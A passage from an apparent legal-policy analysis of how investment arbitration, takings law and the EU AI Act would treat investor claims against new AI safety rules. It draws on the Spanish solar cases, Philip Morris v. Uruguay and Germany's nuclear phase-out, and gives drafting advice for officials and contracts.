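Under the stricter reading, only a specific commitment creates an expectation that the law protects. The tribunal in *El Paso v. Argentina* (2011) counted a commitment as specific if the state made it directly to the investor, or if its precise purpose was to guarantee stability. Ordinary statutes and political speeches did not count, because otherwise every new law would restrict later governments. In *EDF v. Romania*, the tribunal warned investors against treating an investment treaty as "a kind of insurance policy" against legal change.

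Under the broader reading, general legislation can also create an expectation. Investors cannot expect the rules never to change, but those who invested in reliance on the rules can expect the state not to overturn their essential features.

The two readings differ less than they first appear to. Even the *El Paso* tribunal made an exception for a total alteration of the legal framework. The tribunal in *Blusun v. Italy* (2016) held that a state that has made no specific commitment may cut its subsidies, but should do so proportionately and take account of investors who have committed large sums.

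The rival that received no letter would probably lose under either reading if the rule change only delayed it by nine months, because such a delay does not overturn the framework. The difference between the readings would matter if parliament instead permanently banned all new training above the current scale. The rival might then win under the broader reading. Under the stricter one, it would have to show that the ban amounted to a total alteration, or use another argument, for example that the ban was arbitrary.

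### Spain's solar cases

Spain's solar cases are unusually easy to compare because many tribunals have judged largely the same laws under the same treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments, requires states to create "stable, equitable, favourable and transparent conditions". Few other investment treaties impose a duty of stability in their operative text.

Under Royal Decree 661/2007, Spain offered solar producers a guaranteed price, or feed-in tariff. For some plants it ranged from about 23 to 44 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for the first thirty years, updated annually for inflation. Article 44.3 provided for a wider review in 2010 and every four years after that, but exempted existing plants from the revised tariffs. Investors took the exemption as a promise that each plant would keep its tariff for life. It can also be read more narrowly, as covering only the scheduled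 reviews and leaving Spain free to replace the whole scheme.

Investors built far more plants than before, and the incentives became a significant part of a growing deficit in Spain's electricity system. Spain then cut back in stages:

- In 2010 it shortened the solar tariff from thirty years to twenty-five and capped the number of hours a year for which photovoltaic plants could receive it.
- In 2012 it introduced a tax on electricity production.
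- In 2013 and 2014 it abolished the scheme. Producers now received the market price plus a payment that the government calculated from the costs of their type of plant, to give them what it considered a reasonable return of 7.398%.

The tribunal in *Charanne v. Spain* (2016) issued the first award on the merits. It had jurisdiction over the 2010 cuts but not over the later ones. It held that, without a specific commitment, the investors could not expect the law to stay the same, provided that Spain did not "suddenly and unpredictably eliminate the essential characteristics" of the scheme. The investors lost because those features, including the tariff itself, survived the 2010 cuts, as Draguiev (2018) notes in *Legitimate Expectations in Renewable Energy Treaty Arbitrations*.

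In *Eiser v. Spain* (2017) the tribunal ruled on the 2013 and 2014 rules. It agreed that Spain could regulate, but held that the treaty protected investors against total and unreasonable changes. Eiser won because Spain had replaced the arrangement under which Eiser financed its plants with a quite different one that removed the benefits Eiser had counted on. In 2020 an ICSID committee annulled the award because one arbitrator had not disclosed his professional links with the investors' damages expert. The committee did not decide that the tribunal's reasoning on expectations was wrong.

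*Charanne* and *Eiser* differ mainly in the measures they reviewed. Both tribunals held that Spain could adapt its scheme but not destroy its central features. Only the *Eiser* tribunal, which reviewed the later cuts of 2013 and 2014, found that Spain had done that. Other tribunals, however, reached different results on those rules.

| Case | What the tribunal thought the investor could expect | Result |
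|---|---|---|
| *Charanne* (2016) | No sudden removal of the scheme's essential features | Spain won; only the 2010 cuts were in issue |
| *Eiser* (2017) | No total and unreasonable change | Investors won; award annulled in 2020 |
| *Novenergia* (2018) | No radical change, though some loss of value was possible | Investor won |
| *Masdar* (2018) | The tariff for the plants' working life, because a ministry had confirmed it by letter | Investor won |
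| *Stadtwerke München* (2019) | No fixed income for the life of the plant, because proper inquiry would have revealed the risk | Spain won |
| *RWE Innogy* (2019) | No freeze of the law, but no excessive burden either | Investor won in part |

The investors in *Masdar* had a written assurance from the Spanish government. In *Stadtwerke München* the majority relied on Spanish laws and court decisions showing that the payments could change. In *RWE Innogy* the tribunal accepted that the electricity deficit was serious and that the measures were suitable and necessary. It still found the burden disproportionate because some plants would earn well below the return the government itself had called reasonable.

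Yu counted about fifty cases against Spain in late 2024 and reported that tribunals had found a breach in the vast majority of them. Worldwide, there were more than eighty renewable energy cases.

That record probably overstates the danger for an AI safety rule. Spain withdrew payments it had offered to attract investors, whereas most safety rules make businesses bear a cost themselves. The Energy Charter Treaty also contains the word "stable", which most treaties available to an AI developer omit or use only in the preamble. The closest parallel would be a government that exempted existing data centres or models from later safety rules to attract them, then withdrew the exemption.

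### Should investors have a right to stability?

Yu argues that the tribunals in the Spanish cases were wrong to treat legal stability as something investors expect. According to Yu, almost no treaty mentions legitimate expectations in its fair-treatment clause, and hardly any treats stability as part of those expectations. Tribunals took the link between stability and expectations from early awards such as *Tecmed* without testing it against the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties. Yu quotes the *RWE Innogy* tribunal, which feared that if domestic law alone could create expectations, fair treatment would come close to "an overarching stabilization clause".

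A tribunal that presumes every investor expects stability also need not examine what the investor before it knew or could have foreseen. Christian Tomuschat, a dissenting arbitrator in the Spanish cases, pointed out that Spain had kept adjusting its tariffs after 2007 and had openly described the deficit in the preamble to a 2009 decree.

Yu would separate claims about expectations from claims about stability. A claim about expectations would depend on specific commitments. A claim about stability, where a treaty provides for it, would depend on whether the state adopted the new rule in good faith and for a rational reason, and whether it avoided retroactive effects. Tribunals would defer more on substance and could look harder at procedure. Yu doubts that three arbitrators who rely on the parties' evidence can judge a policy in which every change affects prices, technology, the grid and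 public finances at once. Philippe Sands, dissenting in *RENERGY v. Spain*, also treated stability as a separate duty that arises from the treaty's text.

Investors have the strongest case when they must spend nearly all their money at the start. Act No. 180/2005 gave Czech solar producers a guaranteed minimum price for fifteen years, later twenty. The government promoted the scheme at home and abroad as a guarantee. After a solar boom raised electricity prices, the government imposed a levy that reduced what producers received. In *Antaris v. Czech Republic* (2018), the tribunal's majority accepted that the levy was "a transparent device" to avoid investor claims and that a statute can contain a specific guarantee. It still rejected the claim, and according to Yu it saw no evidence that the investor had made proper inquiries.

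Gary Born, the dissenting arbitrator, thought that the Czech Republic had broken a clear promise to a defined class of investors (*Dissenting Opinion of Mr Gary Born*). Solar plants cost a lot to build and little to run, so owners cannot withdraw their money once the plants are built. Investors probably would not have built them, or banks financed them, without the promised fixed price. Born also cited expert evidence that investors who cannot predict the rules demand a higher return or go elsewhere. In his view, the state had obtained cheaper investment by giving the guarantee and should not keep that benefit after withdrawing it.

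Born's argument is persuasive where a state attracted investment with a promise, but less so where the investor simply liked the existing law. Yu's approach could leave a company that was given such a promise with little protection if the state has a rational reason for the change. For AI, the sunk cost is mainly the developer's spending on training a model, since a data centre usually has other uses.

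If tribunals accepted Yu's argument, it would help states more under ordinary treaties than under the Energy Charter Treaty, which uses the word "stable". Where a treaty lacks that word, Yu suggests, it is doubtful that a state owes investors any general duty of stability unless it has agreed to a stabilisation clause. An AI developer would then have to prove a specific commitment or challenge the new rule as arbitrary or discriminatory.

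### Philip Morris v. Uruguay

The leading case on a safety rule is ICSID's *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl v. Oriental Republic of Uruguay* (2016). Three Philip Morris companies, two Swiss and one Uruguayan, challenged two tobacco rules under the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. They asked the tribunal to order Uruguay to withdraw the rules, or else to award them at least $22.3 million.

The first rule, the single presentation requirement of August 2008, allowed only one version of each cigarette brand. The local company, Abal, could sell Marlboro Red but had to withdraw Marlboro Gold, Blue and Green, and in all it lost seven of its thirteen varieties. Uruguay had already banned words such as "light" and "mild", but its health ministry believed smokers still took certain colours as a sign of a safer cigarette. The second rule, the 80/80 regulation of June 2009, required health warnings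 to cover 80% of the front and back of each packet, up from 50%.

Philip Morris argued that it had legitimately expected to go on using its brands and to face no restrictions without a well-reasoned purpose. All three arbitrators rejected this claim. Uruguay had given the companies no undertaking, and rules of general application did not create an expectation that the law would stay the same. Investors also had to inquire in advance about how the rules might change. The tribunal said that makers of harmful goods such as cigarettes could not expect to escape heavier regulation, and that given the international concern about tobacco, "the expectation could only have been of progressively more stringent regulation". It added that a rule is not unfair merely because no other country has tried it.

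Philip Morris also argued that the rules were arbitrary. The tribunal held that arbitrators should show great deference to governments on public health, and that fair and equitable treatment is "not a justiciable standard of good government". It did not matter whether 80% was better than 60% or 75%, since the government had to set some limit. Uruguay did not have to prove that the rules worked, because it was enough that they were reasonable when it adopted them.

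The tribunal had some reservations about the single presentation requirement. It found no detailed prior research and little documentation, and described the rule as something of a "bright idea". The rule's relatively minor effect on Abal's business helped Uruguay, as did the fact that both measures implemented the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with about 180 parties. The tribunal held that Uruguay could rely on the evidence behind the convention without carrying out its own studies.

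Gary Born, whom Philip Morris had appointed, dissented on two points. One was the single presentation requirement, which he thought was arbitrary. It was missing from a draft of 25 July 2008, entered the text on 28 July and reached the minister on 1 August. Uruguay produced no minutes or studies to explain it. The convention did not mention such a rule, and no other country had one. Born accepted that states deserve substantial deference, but he saw less reason for it where officials had apparently not used their expertise.

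His other objection concerned the Uruguayan courts. The Supreme Court had upheld the tobacco statute because it read the text as barring the ministry from requiring warnings above 50%. The administrative court then upheld the 80% warnings because it read the same text as allowing them. Abal lost both cases and had nowhere left to appeal. The majority found this outcome unusual, but not serious enough to amount to a denial of justice.

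Uruguay won after six years, and Philip Morris had to pay the arbitration costs and $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl v. Oriental Republic of Uruguay*, reports that Uruguay still had to pay $2.6 million, and that in 2010 it had nearly relaxed both rules under pressure from the claim.

### Would a tribunal treat AI developers like tobacco companies?

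A state defending a new AI safety rule would want to cite the passage on stricter tobacco rules. It would argue that recent investors in frontier AI could not have expected light regulation to last, given the new laws in the EU and several US states.

The developers' own statements may be better evidence, because the question is what the claimant expected. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic could hardly claim that a testing duty or a 90-day wait had upset its expectations about anything it built afterwards.

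Share offering documents can serve the same purpose, because companies that sell shares to the public normally have to warn buyers of serious risks to the business. A state defending a claim over Anthropic would look for a warning about new AI laws in the company's 2026 offering documents. Such a warning would also weaken the claim of a foreign fund that had the document when it bought the shares.

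A company's statement from November 2026 is weak evidence of what it expected when it signed for a data centre in 2023. The statement also counts mainly against the company that made it, so Amodei's proposals would not prove what Meta or Google expected. Amodei opposes a general pause, so Anthropic could still argue that an indefinite ban on training went beyond anything it had foreseen. A company that asks for regulation also does not accept every rule that follows, including one that officials apply unfairly.

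The developers would answer that governments courted them. They could cite the September 2026 accord, which President Trump signed at an event that also brought support for more data centres. Few governments have welcomed cigarette factories that way in the past twenty years. General encouragement is not normally a specific commitment, but the majority in the Czech solar case gave weight to official promotion of the statutory guarantee. A minister who advertises a legal exemption abroad may therefore help to turn it into a specific commitment.

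AI also lacks anything like the tobacco convention. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it sets broad principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law without prescribing tests or limits for frontier models. *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, questions whether a tribunal would show the same deference where the science is less settled and no such framework exists. Both conditions apply to AI. Scientists agree that there is no safe way to smoke, but they dispute how dangerous frontier models are, and most uses of those models are harmless.

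The tribunal may also have deferred to Uruguay partly because it is a small country with limited resources. The Harvard Law Review comment treats this as an important reason for the deference. The United States and the United Kingdom have their own specialists in AI testing, so they would find it harder to explain why they had done no research before imposing a rule. A ban on large training runs would also hurt a developer far more than the loss of seven cigarette varieties hurt Abal.

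Climate law can partly replace the tobacco comparison, because it shows how an international warning can change what investors may expect. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that states have binding duties to prevent and limit climate change. Two arbitration lawyers, Turmanauli and Louvet du Halgouët (2026), argue in *The Thin Line Between State Regulation and Investor Protection* that anyone who invested after that date has much less reason to expect stable rules on emissions. Earlier investments are harder to judge because several states had disputed the duties before the court ruled, so for those they would look at the host country's law and policy. They expect future claims to be mainly about whether the state acted openly, consulted investors and gave them time to adapt.

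No international court has given a comparable opinion on AI, so tribunals would probably have to decide country by country when developers should have started to expect regulation. In the EU, a developer could hardly have expected to stay unregulated after the AI Act became law in 2024, and developers in California had similar warning once SB 53 passed in 2025. In a country that has no AI statute and whose ministers still promise light rules, a developer might plausibly claim to have been surprised by new rules in 2026.

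Uruguay's win on legitimate expectations is a better guide for AI than its win on arbitrariness, because an AI regulator accused of acting arbitrarily would have to justify the rule with its own evidence.

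## Avoiding promises that later have to be paid for

The specific commitment is the element of an investor's claim that a government controls most directly, because its own officials write and sign it. Many commitments are still made by accident. A minister wants jobs in a constituency, or a negotiator wants to close a deal before a neighbouring country does, and neither is thinking about a safety law that parliament may pass five years later.

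In *Arbitrating Climate Transition*, Zhu (2025) argues that coal investors should expect even radical phase-out laws, so a tribunal should find a breach only if the state broke a specific assurance or discriminated against foreigners. This argument relies on the international effort to limit climate change, which has no counterpart in AI safety. But if tribunals took a similar view of AI, whether a state owed compensation would depend largely on what its officials had promised.

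### Ministers' invitations

In the early 2000s the Canadian province of Nova Scotia wanted more mining and advertised itself as "Open for Business". The Claytons, an American family whose companies needed crushed stone, became interested in a coastal site called Whites Point. Their representative met the natural resources minister, Gordon Balser, at least fifteen times in 2002. On 24 June Balser personally invited the family to open a quarry there, and he later wrote that they should "continue to move the project forward".

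The Claytons spent years and millions of dollars on the environmental assessment. The federal and provincial governments' joint review panel recommended rejecting the quarry, mainly because it conflicted with "community core values". The panel had given no reasonable notice that it would use this test. Both governments followed its advice.

In *Bilcon v. Canada* (2015), the tribunal held that Canada had breached NAFTA in its treatment of the Clayton family's investment. Canada had promised only the customary minimum standard of treatment, which the tribunal agreed was hard to breach. Canada objected that the family had decided to invest before meeting officials. The tribunal replied that official encouragement had been critical to the family's decision to continue and to pay for the environmental assessment.

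The tribunal protected only the Claytons' expectation of a fair assessment, not of approval, under the same law as other applicants and as long as that law did not change. A general ban on coastal quarries, passed before the assessment, would probably not have broken that expectation. The investors had claimed more than $400 million, but in 2019 the tribunal awarded them $7 million for the lost opportunity of a fair assessment.

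Donald McRae, the dissenting arbitrator, thought that the panel had at most broken Canadian law, which was a matter for Canadian courts. He also feared that the award would inhibit environmental reviews. The majority relied heavily on the panel's failure to carry out its legal task, so the minister's encouragement alone would probably not have been enough.

A minister can still invite an AI developer to build, but it is risky to say "You will not face testing requirements here." It is safer to say "We would welcome your application, and the regulator will decide it under the law in force at the time, which we expect to change as models become more capable."

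### Agency letters and safe harbours

Permit offices can create more exposure to compensation claims than ministers, because they write to one company about one decision. Crystallex, a Canadian company, had a contract to develop the Las Cristinas gold deposit in Venezuela but still needed an environmental permit. On 16 May 2007 the environment ministry wrote that it had analysed and approved the company's environmental measures, and that the permit "will be handed over" once Crystallex had posted a bond. The ministry refused the permit in April 2008, and the state terminated the contract in 2011.

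The ICSID tribunal held that a promise creates a legitimate expectation only if it is addressed to the individual investor, precise in content and clear in form. Most of the statements Crystallex cited failed this test. In 2005 the mines minister called the permit "well on track", but the phrase was too vague and the mines ministry did not control the permit. The letter of May 2007 passed, partly because it used the future tense to state a fact and not a possibility. The ministry that controlled the permit had also asked for stamp taxes that fell due only on its issue.

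Venezuela argued that the letter only requested a bond. It also pointed out that Crystallex had told its own shareholders in 2007 that nobody could be sure of the permit. The tribunal still found that the company had legitimately relied on the letter. Similarly, a general risk warning in an AI developer's share documents might do little to defeat a claim that the developer relied on a specific letter from the regulator.

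A tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay $1.202 billion plus interest, according to IISD's *Venezuela ordered to pay US$1.202 billion plus interest to Canadian mining company* (2016). The award was based on more than the letter. The tribunal also found that the refusal was arbitrary and that the state had expropriated the mine.

An AI regulator should avoid writing "We have approved your test plan and will issue the release permit once you pay the fee" unless it has decided to issue the permit. It could instead write: "We have no further questions about the plan you sent on 3 March. This is not a decision on your application."

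An authority should also avoid assurances about another authority's decisions. Venezuela benefited because its mines ministry did not control the permit, but a state cannot count on this defence. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), federal officials had told an American company that it could go on building a landfill, although the municipality had not given a construction permit. The tribunal held that the company had acted prudently in following their advice, in a passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Bilcon of Delaware et. al v. Canada*.

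A *safe harbour* is a rule or guideline under which the authorities treat a company as compliant if it takes certain steps. It encourages companies to adopt good practice before the law is settled. It can also closely resemble a precise written assurance to a small group, especially if only five or six developers qualify.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request. A provider that signs the Code therefore knows from the start that this safe harbour is temporary. An agency can also limit its assurance to stated facts, such as a named model with the abilities it showed in testing. If the model turns out to do more, the assurance no longer applies. An agency should normally withdraw a safe harbour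 only for the future, because penalising a company for conduct the agency had approved would invite a strong legal claim.

### Contracts and data-centre deals

A state that promises regulatory treatment in a contract may have to pay compensation if it breaks that promise. During the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset towards their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract, although the new law stayed in force.

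A contract can also strengthen a treaty claim. Ontario agreed to buy power from a planned offshore wind farm, then imposed a moratorium on offshore wind, citing scientific uncertainty. The developer, Windstream, recovered C$25.2 million from Canada. According to *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the tribunal found that the government had done relatively little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the company in legal limbo. A government that pauses AI training because the evidence is unclear would face the same criticism if it then commissioned no research.

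Investors with contracts do not always win. Italian solar producers had individual twenty-year contracts with the national grid operator when Italy cut their guaranteed tariffs by 17 to 25%. By mid-2026 at least six tribunals had ruled on their claims and reached different results.

A stabilisation clause gives the investor more protection than an ordinary contract does. Some of these clauses promise the investor payment if the rules change, and a safety regulator can easily overlook them because they don't stop the new rule from applying.

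Suppose the contract for the imaginary $4 billion data centre requires the state to compensate the operator if a "change in law" before 2035 raises its costs or reduces its revenue. The contract defines a change in law as any new statute, regulation or official decision. The negotiators were thinking of electricity charges and property tax, but the definition also covers the testing law. When parliament passes that law and the centre is left half idle, the state must make up the lost revenue.

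The clause covers any law that reduces revenue, so the testing law could trigger it without mentioning data centres. The operator would have to prove that the law changed and that the change caused its loss, but not that the state had acted unfairly, so the quality of the safety evidence would hardly matter. Some investment treaties also contain an *umbrella clause*, which obliges the state to honour its undertakings to investors, and the operator might use it to take the contract claim to a treaty tribunal.

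Governments announce the size of data-centre deals more readily than their legal terms. Quinn Emanuel lists Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates and Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India. The contracts for such projects are seldom public, so outsiders cannot tell how many contain clauses that could apply to AI safety law. A government can check its own agreements, including those signed by provinces, cities and state-owned electricity companies.

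Tax terms are easier to find when a legislature enacts them. Under a Virginia law as amended in 2023, data centres can buy equipment free of sales tax until 2035, and the largest investors can qualify until 2050. To qualify, a company must first sign a memorandum with the state's development agency. The exemption covers only tax, so it would not support a claim over safety tests. Whether the state would owe compensation for repealing it early is a harder question, because a company may have built a data centre relying on a signed document that gave an end date.

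Quinn Emanuel estimates that Virginia's incentive programme costs $1.6 billion a year and lists Virginia among the states proposing to cut such incentives. Illinois has taken a cheaper course by suspending its tax incentives only for new data centres, for two years from 1 July 2026. Ireland's energy regulator also aimed its 2021 restrictions at new grid connections around Dublin. A company that has not yet received a benefit can rarely show that it relied on that benefit when it built.

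Quinn Emanuel expects the best evidence for an investor that relied on a benefit to be a written tax agreement, a decree naming the project, a binding permit or a personal undertaking by an authorised official.

### Germany's nuclear extension and its reversal

A parliament can create expectations among investors through legislation, without anyone writing to a company. In 2002 Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, giving each plant a remaining quantity of electricity to produce but no closing date. A new government wanted to keep nuclear power longer as a "bridging technology", and on 28 October 2010 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to extend the plants' lives by an average of twelve years.

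The Fukushima disaster began on 11 March 2011. Five days later the German environment ministry gave notice of a moratorium on nuclear power. That summer parliament cancelled the extension of reactor lifetimes and, for the first time, fixed closing dates, the last of them at the end of 2022. Subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

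The court upheld most of the new law on 6 December 2016. Parliament could cancel the twelve extra years without compensating the companies, because it had granted the years as a matter of policy and the companies had given nothing in return. It could also respond to Fukushima without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous. The court reasoned that, for a high-risk technology, a change in public awareness of the risk may also justify a change in the law.

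Parliament did, however, have to provide for money that companies had spent on their plants in reliance on the extension. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) limits this protection to spending between the vote of 28 October 2010 and the ministry's notice of 16 March 2011, a period of twenty weeks. The companies wanted protection to start earlier, citing the governing parties' coalition agreement of October 2009 and the bill of September 2010, but the court held that investors who act before parliament votes do so at their own risk. After the vote, the companies did not have to expect parliament to reverse its decision within the same legislative period.

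According to the court, a bill can weaken trust in the existing law but cannot create trust in the law it proposes. If other courts reasoned the same way, a government could weaken investors' reliance on the current rules as soon as it introduced an AI safety bill, and could propose relaxing the rules without giving investors grounds to rely on the proposal.

The companies had a stronger claim to the electricity allotted in 2002. Parliament had granted it to make up for ending their unlimited right to run the plants, and had meant it to be a reliable basis for the remaining years. Under the fixed closing dates, RWE and Vattenfall could not use substantial parts of their allotments. The court required parliament to correct this with more operating time, a workable way to sell the allotments, or compensation, which could be less than their full value.

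Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to remedy the violations. It passed a law that July, but in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law had not done so. The government and the four energy companies signed a settlement on 25 March 2021. Its preamble, in the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), commits them to ending all related proceedings, including Vattenfall's arbitration. The sums come from the environment ministry's summary of the talks, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*.

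| Company | Unusable electricity from 2002 | Investments devalued by the 2011 reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | none | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | none | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | none | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
| All four | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,427.5 million |

Germany paid sixteen times as much for the 2002 allotments as for the investments made after the 2010 extension. Quinn Emanuel presents the €1.425 billion paid to Vattenfall as proof that the threat of treaty arbitration can bring compensation. Vattenfall's €4.3 billion claim may have helped, but the Constitutional Court had already required Germany to provide a remedy for the same loss.

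The comparison with AI is imperfect because the court was applying German property law, which does not bind a treaty tribunal, and because reactors run for decades. The distinction between a gift and a bargain should carry over more easily. A government that grants AI companies extra time as a favour can probably withdraw it at modest cost. If it grants the time in exchange for something, such as the companies' agreement to drop a lawsuit or accept a new duty, withdrawing it is likely to cost much more.

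### Exemptions and postponements in the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 a fixed changeover period, until 2 August 2027, to comply.

The other provision is closer to grandfathering. If a company put a "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants, on the market before the Act's high-risk duties began to apply, those duties cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but for private users the exemption has no end date. The Act's bans apply to older systems too.

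Under EU law, a company can normally claim a legitimate expectation only if an authorised body gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. A careful business cannot usually assume that legislation will stay the same, and even a published end date does not guarantee that a benefit will last until then. In *Plantanol* (2009), Germany had withdrawn a tax exemption for some biofuels before the date set in its own legislation. The EU Court of Justice held that a state may do this without exceptional circumstances, but left the national court to decide whether a careful trader could have foreseen the change.

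A frontier developer could rely on Article 111 only for models released before August 2025, and only until 2 August 2027 at the latest. By then those models will be at least two years old, and most will probably have successors. The article also doesn't cover rules outside the AI Act or the developer's next model. A company that keeps an old recruitment tool unchanged because the exemption is open-ended has a somewhat better argument for compensation. The EU could have weakened that argument by giving the exemption an end date.

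In July 2026 the EU also postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The postponement did not extend the deadline for general-purpose models, so a frontier developer gains little from it directly.

If a company cancelled its compliance work because of the postponement and the EU then moved the dates earlier again, the German reasoning would help the company from the day the legislature adopted the postponement, but not from the day the Commission proposed it. Both new dates fall within the term of the present European Parliament, which ends in 2029, so an early reversal would resemble the one the German court criticised. However, EU courts need not follow that reasoning, and a company seeking money from the EU must also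 prove a sufficiently serious breach of its rights. It could more realistically ask for enough time to comply. Once the new dates have passed, companies can no longer rely on the postponement.

A less visible problem with postponement is that each missed deadline makes a state's warnings less convincing, and a state that tightens its rules wants to argue that investors had fair warning.

### Clearing statements and contracts

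Before a letter, speech or agreement goes to an AI company or its investors, a lawyer who knows the planned safety rules should check it against these points:

1. Ask who will make the decision. If another authority will make it, that authority should approve the text, or the official should leave the subject out.
2. Look for statements of future fact, such as "you will receive" or "the rules will not change". Replace them with a description of the procedure.
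3. Say which law will apply. "The law in force when the regulator decides" is safer than "current law".
4. Give every safe harbour, exemption and postponement an end date, and state the facts on which it depends.
5. Record what officials say in meetings. The Claytons could prove their case partly because their representative remembered the meetings in detail and had the minister's letter.
6. Correct mistakes quickly and in writing. The *Crystallex* tribunal looked at each stage of the investment, so a prompt correction can weaken a claim for money the company spends afterwards.
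7. Search every contract for "change in law", "economic equilibrium" and similar terms, and add a carve-out for safety law.

The carve-out might read:

> Nothing in this agreement limits a public authority's power to adopt, change or apply a measure that it reasonably considers necessary to protect people from serious harm by AI systems. Such a measure is not a change in law under this agreement, and the company may not claim money, a price adjustment or more time because of it.

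The word "apply" covers an order against one dangerous model as well as a general statute. "Reasonably" lets arbitrators reject a measure for which safety is only a pretext, which may make the clause acceptable to investors. The same wording has to appear in the land, electricity, tax and loan agreements, because an operator will rely on whichever contract lacks it.

Investors may ask for something in return for the carve-out, such as a lower electricity price. That can be a good bargain for the state, which would pay a known sum now to avoid an unknown one later. The state can still promise stability on matters unrelated to safety, such as the tax rate. The carve-out limits claims under the contract and makes it harder to argue that the company expected the safety rules to stay the same. It does not protect a government that discriminates or acts arbitrarily.

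## Writing the power to change the rules into statutes and licences

The carve-out for safety law protects the state only against companies that sign a contract containing it, and many developers never will. For those developers, the drafter has to put a reservation clause into the statute or licence. The clause matters most when a company invests, because a company that spends money under a law that openly allows stricter rules will find it hard to show that it could reasonably expect the existing rules to last.

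### One company's data under three statutes

Monsanto, an American chemical company, had to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and registration required safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing these data. If the EPA relied on them to assess a rival's pesticide, the rival would save the cost of its own tests. If the EPA published them, the data would no longer be secret.

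Congress rewrote the pesticide statute in 1972 and again in 1978, so Monsanto had submitted its data under three sets of terms. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the Supreme Court asked what the company could have expected when it submitted each batch.

| Date of submission | What the law provided | Could Monsanto expect secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide statute did not mention the use or disclosure of safety data. A general criminal law punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority. | No, because nobody had promised it |
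| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets. The EPA could not publish those secrets, or use them to assess a rival's product without consent. | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Data on new active ingredients had ten years of exclusive use. Rivals who relied on data had to offer payment until the fifteenth year. The EPA could disclose most safety data at any time. | Only within the limits in the statute |

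The Court first held that trade secrets count as property under the Constitution if state law treats them as property. It then found that Monsanto's expectations were important enough to settle the matter for much of the data. Only the data from 1972 to 1978 could give Monsanto a right to payment, because only then was there an "explicit governmental guarantee". After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and kept submitting data to sell its products. The Court held that this exchange was not a taking, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

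The ruling on the earliest data is a less reliable guide. The Court reasoned that pesticides had long caused public concern, so the government might well decide that disclosure was in the public interest. Justice O'Connor did not join that part of the opinion. By 1984 the federal government had regulated pesticides for nearly 75 years, but the first American frontier AI laws date from 2025. An AI developer could argue that a silent statute gave it much less warning than Monsanto had.

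The EPA also argued that the 1978 statute had overridden whatever property rights Monsanto held under state law. The Court replied that the constitutional protection would mean nothing if Congress could override property rights this way. Congress was free to change the terms for new data, but it could not cancel the earlier guarantee without paying. A reservation clause therefore has to be in force before the company invests. Adding one to an AI statute in 2027 would do little about money developers spent in 2025 relying on a promise.

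### Letting arbitrators set the price

Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, the Court did not order anyone to pay Monsanto. The 1978 statute required a rival that relied on Monsanto's data to offer compensation, and either side could go to binding arbitration if they disagreed on the amount. Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation under the Tucker Act only if arbitration left it with less than the data had lost in market value.

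A lower court had blocked the EPA from using the new provisions. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because Monsanto had a way to obtain payment. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for a safety regulator, because a route to compensation allows a rule to stay in force while the parties argue about money. Congress had also arranged for the competitor that benefited to pay first.

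An AI regulator could use the same arrangement if it wanted to rely on one developer's safety tests to assess another developer's similar model. The second developer would pay part of the cost of the tests. The arrangement fits publication less well, because no single competitor benefits and the loss is harder to value.

### AI disclosure duties as takings

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level information about their training data, such as its sources and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that this information was a trade secret and that forcing the company to publish it took property without compensation. On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. In June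 the case was before a federal appeals court.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more detailed disclosure duties to cause more serious disputes. AI companies rely heavily on trade secrecy because copyright and patents protect trained models poorly. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public. Outsiders can also learn a good deal from limited information. For example, they can use details of how a company collects data to plant harmful examples in its next training set.

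An American court would work through such a claim in three steps:

1. It asks whether the company has lost something that counts as property. After *Monsanto*, a genuine trade secret does.
2. It asks whether the rule destroys all the property's economic value. If so, the government normally has to pay, but judges disagree about whether this "total wipeout" rule applies to anything other than land.
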